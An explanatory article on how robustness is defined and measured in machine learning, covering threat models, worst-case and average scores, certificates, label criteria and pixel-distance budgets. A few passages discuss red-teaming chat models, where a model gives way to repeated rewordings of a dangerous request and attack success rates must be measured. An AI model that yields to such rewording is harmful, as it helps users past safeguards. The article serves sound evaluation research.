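# Why robustness is defined differently for images, text, tables and different kinds of model

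## What a claim of robustness has to specify

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a trained model to keep behaving as it should when its inputs change. It drew wide attention in the 2010s, after researchers found that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network name the wrong object. People now also expect robustness from models that read text, screen payments, detect malware and hold conversations, and each field defines and measures it differently. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers and concluded that robustness is "ill-defined", because different branches of machine learning approach it from different viewpoints.

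The claim "this model is robust" can't be tested on its own, because it doesn't specify which failures would count against it. An image classifier may cope with faint noise but fail in fog. A bank's fraud detector may catch a thief who changes the amount of a payment but miss one who splits it into ten. A chat model may refuse a dangerous request but comply with the fiftieth rewording of it.

### Four blanks

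The most explicit list of the blanks comes from two philosophers, Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*. A claim of robustness needs a target, which is the thing that must stay stable, and a modifier, which is the thing that changes. It needs a domain, meaning the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers. And it needs a tolerance, the amount by which the target may move before the claim fails. Whether one definition can serve every case is a matter of dispute, but this one works well as a checklist. With the subscripts removed, their formula is:

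for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

A target T is robust to a modifier M if no change to M within the domain D moves T by more than the tolerance α. The notation do(M = m), which comes from the study of causation, means setting the modifier to the value m. T | do(M = m) is the target after that intervention, and d measures how far it has moved.

| | Image classifier | Fraud detector | Chat model |
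|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The label it gives a photograph | The share of fraudulent payments it flags | Its refusal to help with a dangerous request |
| Modifier | The pixel values | The fields of the payment record that the payer controls | The wording of the user's messages |
| Domain | Every image in which no pixel value moves by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 | Every change that costs the fraudster less than €50 | Whatever a user can write in 100 attempts |
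| Tolerance | None: the label must stay the same | A fall of two percentage points | One harmful answer per 1,000 users, as a named judge decides |

The entries are invented, but they make each engineer's claim testable. The limits in the domain row (8 steps, €50, 100 attempts) are budgets. If an attacker makes the changes, the claim also has to state what the attacker wants and knows, such as whether the fraudster has a copy of the detector. Security researchers call the full statement a threat model.

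Because the formula begins "for every", a single exception inside the domain makes the claim false, however unlikely that exception is. Every useful model performs worse under some conditions, so none can be called robust without specifying a limited domain. The tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A model can also be stable without being good. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" meets the definition with a tolerance of zero, so they hold that robustness is worth analysing only in a model that already does well on ordinary unseen data.

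### The worst case over a permitted set

Work on deliberate attacks mostly uses a narrower formula, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took from the older field of robust optimisation:

ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an input, such as a photograph stored as a long list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training sets. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum is the largest loss that any change in S can cause for a given input, and E averages this over all the inputs the model is likely to receive. So ρ(θ) is the expected loss when an attacker makes the most harmful allowed change to every input. Training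 a robust model means looking for parameters that make ρ(θ) small.

The set S contains every change the attacker may make. For images, Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture which images people see as similar, and they used the set of changes that alter no pixel value by more than a fixed amount ε. They left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

Adding δ to x makes sense for pixels but much less for words. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses a formulation that suits more kinds of input. It takes a region of allowed versions of x and keeps only those that are valid inputs, which excludes, for example, an image with a pixel brighter than white. The remaining versions form the permitted set, and x is the reference input. An adversarial example is a member of the permitted set on which the model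 gives a wrong answer.

The formula specifies the target (the loss), the modifier (the input) and the domain (S), but not the tolerance. It returns a number without setting the largest acceptable value. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ρ(θ) is the share of inputs on which a perfect attacker would succeed, and one minus that share is the model's true robust accuracy.

### Attackers and natural shifts

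Many failures involve no attacker. Freiesleben and Grote recall a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did, until a field study in Thailand, where it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Nobody had arranged the lighting to fool it. This is a natural shift, and the usual way of scoring it replaces the maximum with an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as:

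E over c in C [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here f is the classifier, c is a corruption such as fog or motion blur, weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world, and P is the probability that the classifier still gives the right label. The ImageNet-C test set applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to a standard collection of photographs. It generates the corruptions the same way for every classifier, whereas an attacker tailors each change to the model and the picture.

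Average and worst-case scores can differ greatly. A classifier that misreads a certain photograph under one in a thousand of the permitted noise patterns has an average score of 99.9% on that photograph and a worst-case score of zero. The average matters to the owner if the noise comes from a cheap camera sensor, but it gives little assurance if someone is using a computer to search for the pattern that causes the error.

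Worst-case measures can also be useful when the variation is natural and there is no attacker. A hospital group, for example, can reasonably ask how its model performs at the worst of its forty sites. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is then average accuracy at a site, and the domain is the list of sites.

### Robust accuracy, attack success rate and certificates

The true worst case usually can't be computed, so published scores report a related quantity. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines two such scores. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still answers correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Attack success rate, for a classifier, is the share of initially correct inputs on which the attack succeeds. One of the paper's networks, trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10 (a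 standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes), classified 84.22% of test images correctly before the attack and 49.43% after it. The attack therefore reduced accuracy by 34.79 percentage points, which is 41.31% of the original 84.22, so the attack success rate was 41.31%. Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not add up to 100% here because images that the model got wrong from the start count against robust accuracy but are excluded from the success rate.

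The two measures can rank models differently. In the same experiments, under the same attack and budget, one network had a robust accuracy of 51.31% and an attack success rate of 36.82%, while another had a robust accuracy of 43.40% and a success rate of 34.11%. The second network looks safer by success rate, but it gives fewer right answers under attack because it gave fewer right answers to begin with.

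Chat models often have no correct label to start from, so an attack success rate needs more explanation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and that nobody can interpret it without knowing what that quantity is. A report has to state what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes and under what conditions, who or what judges the answers, and how repeated tries combine into one result. They point out that precision alone is not enough, since one could define an undesirable answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such answers very accurately.

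A certificate is a proof that no member of the permitted set changes the model's answer on a given input. The permitted set around a photograph contains too many images to test one by one, so the proof has to cover them all at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network. If the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, no permitted change can alter the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which such a proof succeeds.

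An input may be safe even if the proof fails, because the intervals usually include combinations of values that no real input produces. Li, Xie and Li (2020) stress in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that "not verified" can mean either that the model is vulnerable or that the method is too loose to show that it isn't. Some certificates are also probabilistic, with a small stated chance of error.

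### Ceilings and floors

A single successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, provided the changed input lies in the permitted set. A failed attack proves very little, because a network that withstands one attack may still fail against a more effective or an unseen one, as *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes. This has happened repeatedly. Tjeng and colleagues describe defences that seemed successful when published, until other researchers designed attacks for those particular defences, now known as adaptive attacks.

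A certificate rules out every attack, including those not yet invented, but only within its permitted set. A proof for changes of up to 2 steps per pixel does not cover a change of 3 steps or a rotation of the picture. A certificate can also fail because of how it is implemented. Jung and Szyller cite work in which rounding errors in computer arithmetic created vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

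The two kinds of claim are also undermined by different evidence. A reported robust accuracy of 49.43% means that the model fails on about half the inputs, so one more adversarial example does not refute it, as Jung and Szyller observe. A better attack undermines the figure by lowering it. A certificate covers every permitted change to one input, so a single counterexample refutes it.

Attacks therefore put a ceiling on true robust accuracy and certificates put a floor under it. Take 100 test inputs. The model answers 90 correctly before any attack, 40 of those survive the attack, and a verifier certifies 25 of the 40. The fate of 85 inputs is now settled:

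- 10 were wrong from the start.
- 50 have a demonstrated failure.
- 25 have a proof of safety.

The other 15 survived the attack but were not certified, so whether they are robust is unknown. True robust accuracy on these inputs therefore lies between 25% and 40%. The measured attack success rate is 50 out of 90, or about 56%, but a perfect attack might reach 65 out of 90, or about 72%. For the same model, a stronger attack that breaks five more inputs would lower the upper bound on robust accuracy to 35%, and a tighter verifier that certifies five more would raise the lower bound to 30%.

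These bounds apply to the hundred inputs in the test. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that certified accuracy is also a lower bound for inputs in general, under an assumption about how well separated the classes are. However, that bound refers to the whole distribution of inputs, which a test only samples.

The gap between the bounds varies widely in practice. Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier that, given enough time, determines whether a network is robust at each input, and ran it to completion on some small networks that read handwritten digits. At a large budget, one of these networks had an apparent robust accuracy of 60.78% under a strong standard attack, while earlier certificates guaranteed 37.51%. The exact figure was 51.02%, so the attack had missed failures on almost a tenth of the test images. For a network of the same design at a quarter of the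 budget, the attack's estimate was off by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Exact answers are rare because the computation becomes intractable as networks grow.

Some of the gap comes from weak attacks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) fixed several flaws in a standard attack and found that measured accuracy fell by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, in one case to within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound. The rest can come from the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) warns that certified accuracy may drop just because the evaluators used a different verification method from the one used to train the model.

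Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy don't always show which of two networks is more robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) includes an example on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 steps per pixel. One network kept 68.39% accuracy under attack and had certificates for 65.08% of images, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about three points. The network that had served as its teacher kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at roughly zero. The teacher's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from near zero to 72.41%, a range that contains the other network's entire range.

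The ceiling also depends on every counted attack being valid. Suppose that 10 of the 50 successful attacks in the worked example were invalid, either because they changed the picture more than the permitted set allows or because the model's new answer was right for the altered picture. Only 40 demonstrated failures would remain, and the ceiling would go back up from 40% to 50%.

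## Which answer counts as wrong after the input has changed

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", an attacker alters the photograph, and the classifier then labels it "dog". Someone may call this a failure because the answer changed, because the original photograph showed a cat, or because the altered one still does. For most small alterations, all three criteria lead to the same result. The results differ if the classifier mislabeled the original photograph or if the alteration made the cat look like a dog.

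### Three criteria

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found competing definitions in the research literature that correspond to all three complaints. In their notation, x is the reference input, x′ is a changed version from the permitted set, h is the model, and c is the function that gives an input's correct label. An attack succeeds if some x′ meets the condition in the table.

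| Criterion | Condition | The new answer differs from |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the model's old answer |
| Original label | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the true label of the original input |
| New label | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the true label of the changed input |

Diochnos and colleagues call the second criterion "corrupted instance" and the third "error region". The worst-case formula of Mądry and colleagues uses the original label, because y stays fixed while the change δ varies. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy, as normally reported, also use the original label.

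If no permitted change alters the true label, c(x′) = c(x), the original-label and new-label criteria are identical. If the model was also right about the original input, h(x) = c(x), then all three criteria, including prediction change, are identical.

Researchers can check the first assumption on every test input, but the second is harder to check because it concerns every member of the permitted set. In some tasks the second assumption holds because of what the label means. For example, a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent after a thief adds to its record, so the correct label stays the same. In other tasks the label describes the input itself, as with a picture of a handwritten digit, and a large enough change to the input changes the correct label.

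### A learned rule with fifteen conditions too many

Diochnos and colleagues compared the criteria on rules simple enough for exact calculation. The inputs are strings of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the budget is the number of bits the attacker may flip. Suppose the true rule answers "yes" only when five particular bits are all 1, and the learned rule answers "yes" only when those five and 15 others are all 1. The learned rule is then wrong only when the five bits are all 1 and at least one of the other 15 is 0, which happens on 1/32 − 1/2²⁰ of inputs, or about 3.1%.

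The average number of flips that an attacker needs depends on the criterion:

- **Prediction change.** The learned rule nearly always answers "no". To get a "yes", the attacker has to turn every 0 among the 20 bits into a 1, and on average 10 of them are 0. The one input in about a million that already gets a "yes" needs a single flip, which adds 1/2²⁰ to the average.
- **Original label.** The count is the same, except that inputs the rule already gets wrong need no flips. These are 1/32 of all inputs, and under the first criterion they needed 7.5 flips on average. The result is 10 − 7.5/32, or about 9.8.
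- **New label.** The attacker needs an input on which the learned rule and the true rule disagree. Setting the five bits to 1 is enough, provided one of the other 15 is 0, which is almost always so. On average 2.5 of the five are 0, so the answer is 2.5, plus a negligible 1/2¹⁵.

The paper's theorems agree with these figures. For prediction change, the formula is half the number of bits in the learned rule, plus a tiny correction, which gives exactly 10 + 1/2²⁰ flips. For the other two criteria, the theorems give only ranges that contain the figures: 5 to 20.5 flips for the original label and 0.3 to 6 for the new label.

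The gap arises because most of the mistakes an attacker can easily cause leave the learned rule's answer unchanged. When the attacker sets the five bits to 1, the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", but the learned rule still answers "no". Only the new-label criterion counts this as a failure.

Now suppose that the algorithm learns the true rule perfectly. No input exists on which it is wrong, so under the new-label criterion its robustness is infinite. Under the other two the attacker needs only 2.5 + 1/32 flips on average, because changing five bits is easier than changing twenty. The same counting gives the share of inputs on which three flips are enough:

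| | Flawed rule (20 bits) | Perfect rule (5 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Average flips, prediction change | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Average flips, original label | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Average flips, new label | 2.5 | infinite |
| Failures within 3 flips, prediction change | 0.13% | 81% |
| Failures within 3 flips, original label | 3.2% | 81% |
| Failures within 3 flips, new label | 81% | 0% |

By the first two criteria, then, an engineer who corrected the flawed rule would have made it about four times easier to attack.

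Real learning algorithms can produce rules like the flawed one. Diochnos and colleagues ran a textbook method that starts by requiring all 100 bits and drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example contradicts it. When the true rule needed 20 or more bits, "yes" examples were so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost never included one, and the learned rule kept all 100 requirements. Its measured robustness was about 50 flips under the first two criteria, but only about half the number of bits in the true rule under the third. With a second algorithm, which never learned a rule longer than the true one, the three criteria gave nearly the same robustness for long rules. So the choice of criterion matters most when a model changes its answer too rarely.

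*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case. A parity rule answers according to whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer. If the attacker may flip one bit, a model that has learned the rule perfectly therefore fails on every input under the original-label criterion. A classifier that labels every picture "cat", however, is perfectly robust under prediction change. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes, once the budget grows large enough to permit every possible input, a model that always gives the same answer scores best under the original-label criterion, while the true rule scores best under the new-label criterion.

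### Pictures that become another digit

Nobody attacks parity rules in practice, so it matters whether the changes permitted in researchers' actual tests can alter the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They wanted pictures that people would read as a new digit while the model's answer stayed the same. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, because the model is invariant, or unresponsive, to a change that alters the correct answer.

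Their program took a test digit, searched the training set for a picture of a different digit that closely matched it after small shifts and rotations, and changed the test digit to look as much like that picture as a set limit allowed. Two versions limited the change in each pixel's brightness, one to 0.3 and the other to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third version changed as few pixels as possible, by any amount. Each version produced 100 pictures. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand within the same limits.

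Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with an equal number of untouched digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label that differed from the original. All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched digits, so the task was not ambiguous. The program changed the digit that people saw in 21% of pictures at the 0.3 budget and 37% at 0.4. The hand edits did so in 26% and 88% at the same budgets. The attack that minimised the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55% of its pictures, and changed about 26 pixels on average in those.

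Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network, whose designers had proved that, on 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the correct answer. On the 100 pictures the program made within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, which counts as near-perfect robustness under the original-label criterion. It matched the human labels on 63% of those pictures. On the 50 hand-edited pictures it matched them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network will keep answering "3" throughout a region that includes some pictures of a 5.

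Networks trained to resist attack did worse on these pictures than an undefended network. Among the pictures at the 0.3 budget that people had relabelled, the undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, while a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. A model trained against changes of only 0.2 was also wrong more often than the undefended network on pictures at the larger budgets. Robust accuracy doesn't measure these errors, because it counts keeping the old label as a success.

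Choosing a smaller budget solves only part of the problem. If the budget exceeds the smallest change that turns a picture into something else, a model can score perfectly only by ignoring some changes of meaning. A smaller budget avoids this, but the model may still be fooled by a change that exceeds the budget and leaves the meaning alone, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. A distance measure that always put pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things would solve both problems. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

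Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such unresponsive networks do well on ordinary test digits because a tidy dataset contains clues that small changes to pixels hardly affect but that have little to do with the task. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that the digit is an 8. Shifting and rotating the training pictures made networks rely less on such clues, but networks trained that way to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

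A change of 0.4 per pixel equals 102 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, far more than the usual budget of 8 for small colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large budgets. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, have since found the same kind of change at the usual budget, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their best network had 73.71% robust accuracy and got 2,629 attacked pictures wrong. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label these. A picture counted as valid if two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, typically because the picture now clearly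 showed an object of another class.

Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%. The evidence is weaker than in the digit study, because all three people belonged to the research team and some of the pictures were hard to read even before the attack. Taken at face value, it suggests that a little over a quarter of the network's apparent failures came from the criterion for a wrong answer, and that the other 1,902 were real.

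### Edge changes in graphs

A graph here is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as research papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. The usual attack adds or removes a limited number of edges, and researchers have mostly assumed that this does not change a node's correct class. People can at least look at an altered photograph to check such an assumption, but nobody can tell by looking at a large graph whether a few changed edges have changed the correct class of a node.

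In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on artificial graphs generated from known probabilities. Each node is randomly assigned one of two classes. Its features come from a bell curve centred on a different point for each class, and it is about four times as likely to connect to a given node of its own class as to one of the other class. In the training graphs of 1,000 nodes, a node has about three neighbours of its own class and slightly less than one of the other. Someone who knows these probabilities can calculate which class is more likely for any node, given everything the graph shows. The Bayes classifier always picks that class, and no classifier makes fewer errors on average. Gosch and colleagues used it as their reference for the truth.

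With this reference, an edge change is adversarial if the network was right before the change and the change alters the network's answer but not the reference class. If the change alters the reference class but not the network's answer, the network is over-robust. The equivalent for images is the digit that people read as a 5 but the model still classifies as a 3.

Permitted changes often altered the reference class. In graphs where the two classes' features differed by one standard deviation, adding one edge to a node of the other class changed the reference class of 9.1% of test nodes. Adding three such edges changed it for 46.8%. Some studies allow an attacker two more changes than the node has edges, and at that budget the figure was 99.4%. With the same budget, the figure fell to 9.1% when the features differed by five standard deviations, because the features alone then nearly determined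 the class.

To measure how much this inflates robustness scores, Gosch and colleagues counted the edge changes each network withstood and calculated the share that came after the reference class had changed. For a standard design, the graph convolutional network, the share was 30.3% in one setting where edges carried most of the information. That figure comes from a deliberately weak attack, which linked each node to the nodes of the other class that most resembled it. Under Nettack, an established and stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. Under strong attacks, the networks ranked in the same order whether or not the scores included over-robustness, but under weak attacks the order could change. Combining the network with a method that spreads the known labels along the edges cut the 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

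Gosch and colleagues found that papers with a single link in Cora-ML, a real citation graph, typically kept their predicted class through more than ten link changes. The researchers suspect over-robustness but can't measure it, because no one can calculate a Bayes classifier for a real citation graph.

The meaning of the reference is also debatable. In these artificial graphs, a node gets its class before its edges, so adding edges changes the evidence about the node's class but not the class itself. Suppose the node is a fraudster's account with newly bought links to honest customers. An investigator would want the model to keep flagging the account. Over-robustness is therefore clearly a defect only where the edges help determine the node's class.

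### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

The choice of criterion also affects the well-known claim that a model may have to give up ordinary accuracy to become robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed that networks trained to resist attack became less accurate on ordinary images than standard networks once both had plenty of training data. They then built a simple task and proved that the two goals conflict in it.

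In that task the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each only slightly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it correctly more than 99% of the time. The attacker may shift every feature by a small amount, too little to disguise the strong feature but enough to reverse the correlation of all the weak ones. The theorem limits robust accuracy to at most 19δ for any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate can therefore keep at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can keep at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

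The factor of 19 arises because the classifier can't distinguish two kinds of input. In 95% of cases the strong feature matches the label, and the attack makes the weak features indicate the opposite label. In the other 5% the strong feature is wrong even without an attack, while the weak features indicate the correct label. The features disagree in the same way in both cases, so classifying the attacked inputs correctly means misclassifying the unattacked ones in the 5%. The attacked inputs are 19 times as common (95 to 5), so each percentage point of ordinary accuracy lost allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

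This argument scores every answer against the original label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that the conflict appears only because of that choice. Under their definition, a change counts as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. They prove that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, the model that minimises any weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial error is itself a Bayes classifier, so there is no trade-off between the two. Gosch and colleagues prove a similar result for a node newly added to a graph. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features together are better evidence than the strong one, so the attack reverses the Bayes classifier's answer, and an accurate model that follows the weak features makes no error under this definition.

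Suggala and colleagues note, however, that the conflict returns if the reference is not a Bayes classifier. If the reference is a person who notices only the strong feature, the attack leaves that person's answer unchanged. A model that changes its answer is then wrong by the person's standard, and the conflict returns in full. Tsipras and colleagues had remarked that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Whether accuracy and robustness conflict therefore depends on whether the reference is what people perceive or what the data best support. The original-label criterion also causes no conflict if no permitted change alters the Bayes classifier's answer, which is a version of the second assumption.

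Other researchers have changed the definition in different ways for the same purpose. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) points out that under the usual robust error, a model that reproduces the true probabilities of the labels is not optimally robust, and proposes an error measure for which it is optimal. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) would let the required robustness vary with how far apart the classes are, and *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) looks for the most robust classifier among those with the best possible accuracy. Some of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable without a new definition. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that several classifiers can be optimally robust in the usual sense and still differ in ordinary accuracy, so the loss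 can depend on which of them training finds.

These theorems describe ideal classifiers and don't show that real networks lose accuracy only because of how their answers are scored. On CIFAR-10, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 1,902 valid pictures, which still count as errors when people supply the reference labels.

### Changed inputs have no labels

The new-label criterion avoids the paradox of the perfect rule, but researchers can rarely measure it. A test set has correct labels for its own inputs but not for the versions an attacker might create. An evaluator can therefore check a changed input against its original label using only that label and the model, but needs information from outside the data to check it against the new label. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, call the criterion "typically not measurable"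 for this reason and use the original label instead. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the new-label criterion but acknowledge this problem.

One remedy is to ask for the correct answer to the changed input. For a rule like the one with five bits, an evaluator who can get the correct answer for any string can recover the whole rule with one question per bit. Each question sets one bit to 0 and the rest to 1, and the answer is "no" exactly when the rule requires that bit to be 1. For pictures and text, researchers have to ask people to label the changed inputs, which takes time. Tramèr and colleagues made a single set of pictures and reused it for all their models mainly because human labels are expensive.

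Without such questions, even unlimited data may not be enough. Gourdeau and colleagues imagine a task in which the first two bits of every natural input are equal, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. The learner can't tell which from any number of examples, and its ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the choice. But flipping one of the two bits makes them differ, and a learner that has picked the wrong bit then gives the wrong answer. Averaged over the two possible labelling rules, an attacker who can flip one bit succeeds against any learner at least half the time. Without assumptions about the data distribution, the same problem arises for every nontrivial set of candidate rules.

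Diochnos and colleagues respond by distinguishing the definition of robustness from the method of estimating it. An evaluator can adopt the new-label criterion as the definition and use the original label as an approximation, which is reasonable where permitted changes seldom alter the true label. Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures from the benchmark, but their raters saw only pictures for which the network's answer differed from the original label. The 7,371 pictures counted as correct may include some that no longer show the original object, where the network should have changed its answer and did not. To find those errors, raters would have to relabel these pictures as well.

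## Images and sound: changes a person would not notice

Asking people to label every changed picture is impractical, so image researchers usually permit only changes too small to see and reuse the original label. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. If a person can see no difference between two pictures, the pictures have the same correct label.
2. A model should give both pictures that label.
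3. If the numerical distance between two pictures is below some limit ε, a person can see no difference between them.

It follows that a model should give the correct label to every version of a picture within distance ε.

The first premise is safe to assume when labels record what people see, such as "cat" or "truck". It is less safe for a medical scan whose label comes from a biopsy, because scans of healthy and sick patients can look alike even to a radiologist. The second premise is the definition of accuracy, and most of the criticism concerns the third.

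Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, explain how that premise came about. A precise definition of "visually similar" would have to capture human perception, which they call "extraordinarily difficult". Researchers therefore settled on the convention that a changed picture is a valid adversarial example if and only if it lies within ε of the original. Pictures that are close enough together do look alike, but the "only if" goes further than the argument needs, because pictures can also look alike when they are far apart.

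### Three distances in a small photograph

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. If δ is the list of changes to those numbers, the three common distances are:

- **L∞**, the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|.
- **L2**, the straight-line distance: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²).
- **L0**, the number of pixels that change at all, by any amount. Some researchers count single colour values instead.

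The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in L∞, which is 8 steps per value, and 0.5 in L2. If every value moves by 8 steps, the L2 length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

| Change to the photograph | L∞ (steps) | L2 | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 8 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One colour value in one pixel moves by 127 steps | 127 | 0.50 | 1 |
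| A 5 × 5 patch turns from black to white | 255 | 8.66 | 25 |
| A picture that is half black, half white moves sideways by one pixel | 255 | 9.80 | 32 |
| The same move, with halves that differ by only 26 steps | 26 | 1.00 | 32 |

Neither budget contains the other. The L2 budget allows one value to change by 127 steps, which the L∞ budget forbids, but it allows only 254 of the 3,072 values to change by 8 steps. A budget is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the picture. ImageNet models usually take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, and at that size a change of only 4 steps in every value has an L2 length of about 6.1.

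The last two rows show changes that the convention leaves out. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the colour of one column of 32 pixels along the edge between the halves. This would not matter to someone identifying what the picture shows, but it exceeds both budgets even when the edge is faint. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about one-pixel shifts of most images, for every distance in this family.

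Researchers chose L∞ partly because a small change measured by L∞ is more likely to preserve an image's label than a small change measured by the alternatives. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the example of a 7 and a 9 from the MNIST digits that differ in 91 pixels and are 3.21 apart in L2. Noise that changes all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.3 leaves it readable but has an L2 length of 8.4, so by L2 the 7 is closer to the 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. By L∞ the noisy copy is closer, at 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 (the sum of all the changes) do better in other examples, and that at large budgets L∞ also permits changes that turn one digit into another.

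The third premise can also fail. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed people pairs of images that were closer together in Lp distance than the usual thresholds require, and the participants often named a different object or digit for each image in a pair. Earlier work had found images that look alike but are far apart in Lp distance. Sharif and colleagues concluded that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

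### Attackers who have no reason to hide

Suppose the third premise were true and some distance matched human vision perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues would still object, because they looked for a real system whose attackers must keep their changes invisible and did not find a convincing one. They sorted attackers by what each has to preserve:

| The attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No convincing example found |
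| The content of a given input | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An innocent appearance | A voicemail gives a hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Some content the attacker wants to deliver | Spam or malware |
| Nothing | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

People watching a pirated video of a fight will put up with cropping and an odd border as long as they can see the fight. Even in researchers' favourite example, a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, the attacker gains little from subtlety, because covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

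Defenders of small budgets can still argue that robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness to larger ones, even if no criminal relies on invisible noise. An attacker who may redraw a picture may also change each value by 8 steps, so a model that fails under the small change fails against this attacker too. The argument holds only if the attacker can actually make the small changes. A vandal with a sticker can't set every pixel in a car's camera, so a model doesn't need to resist faint noise to resist the vandal.

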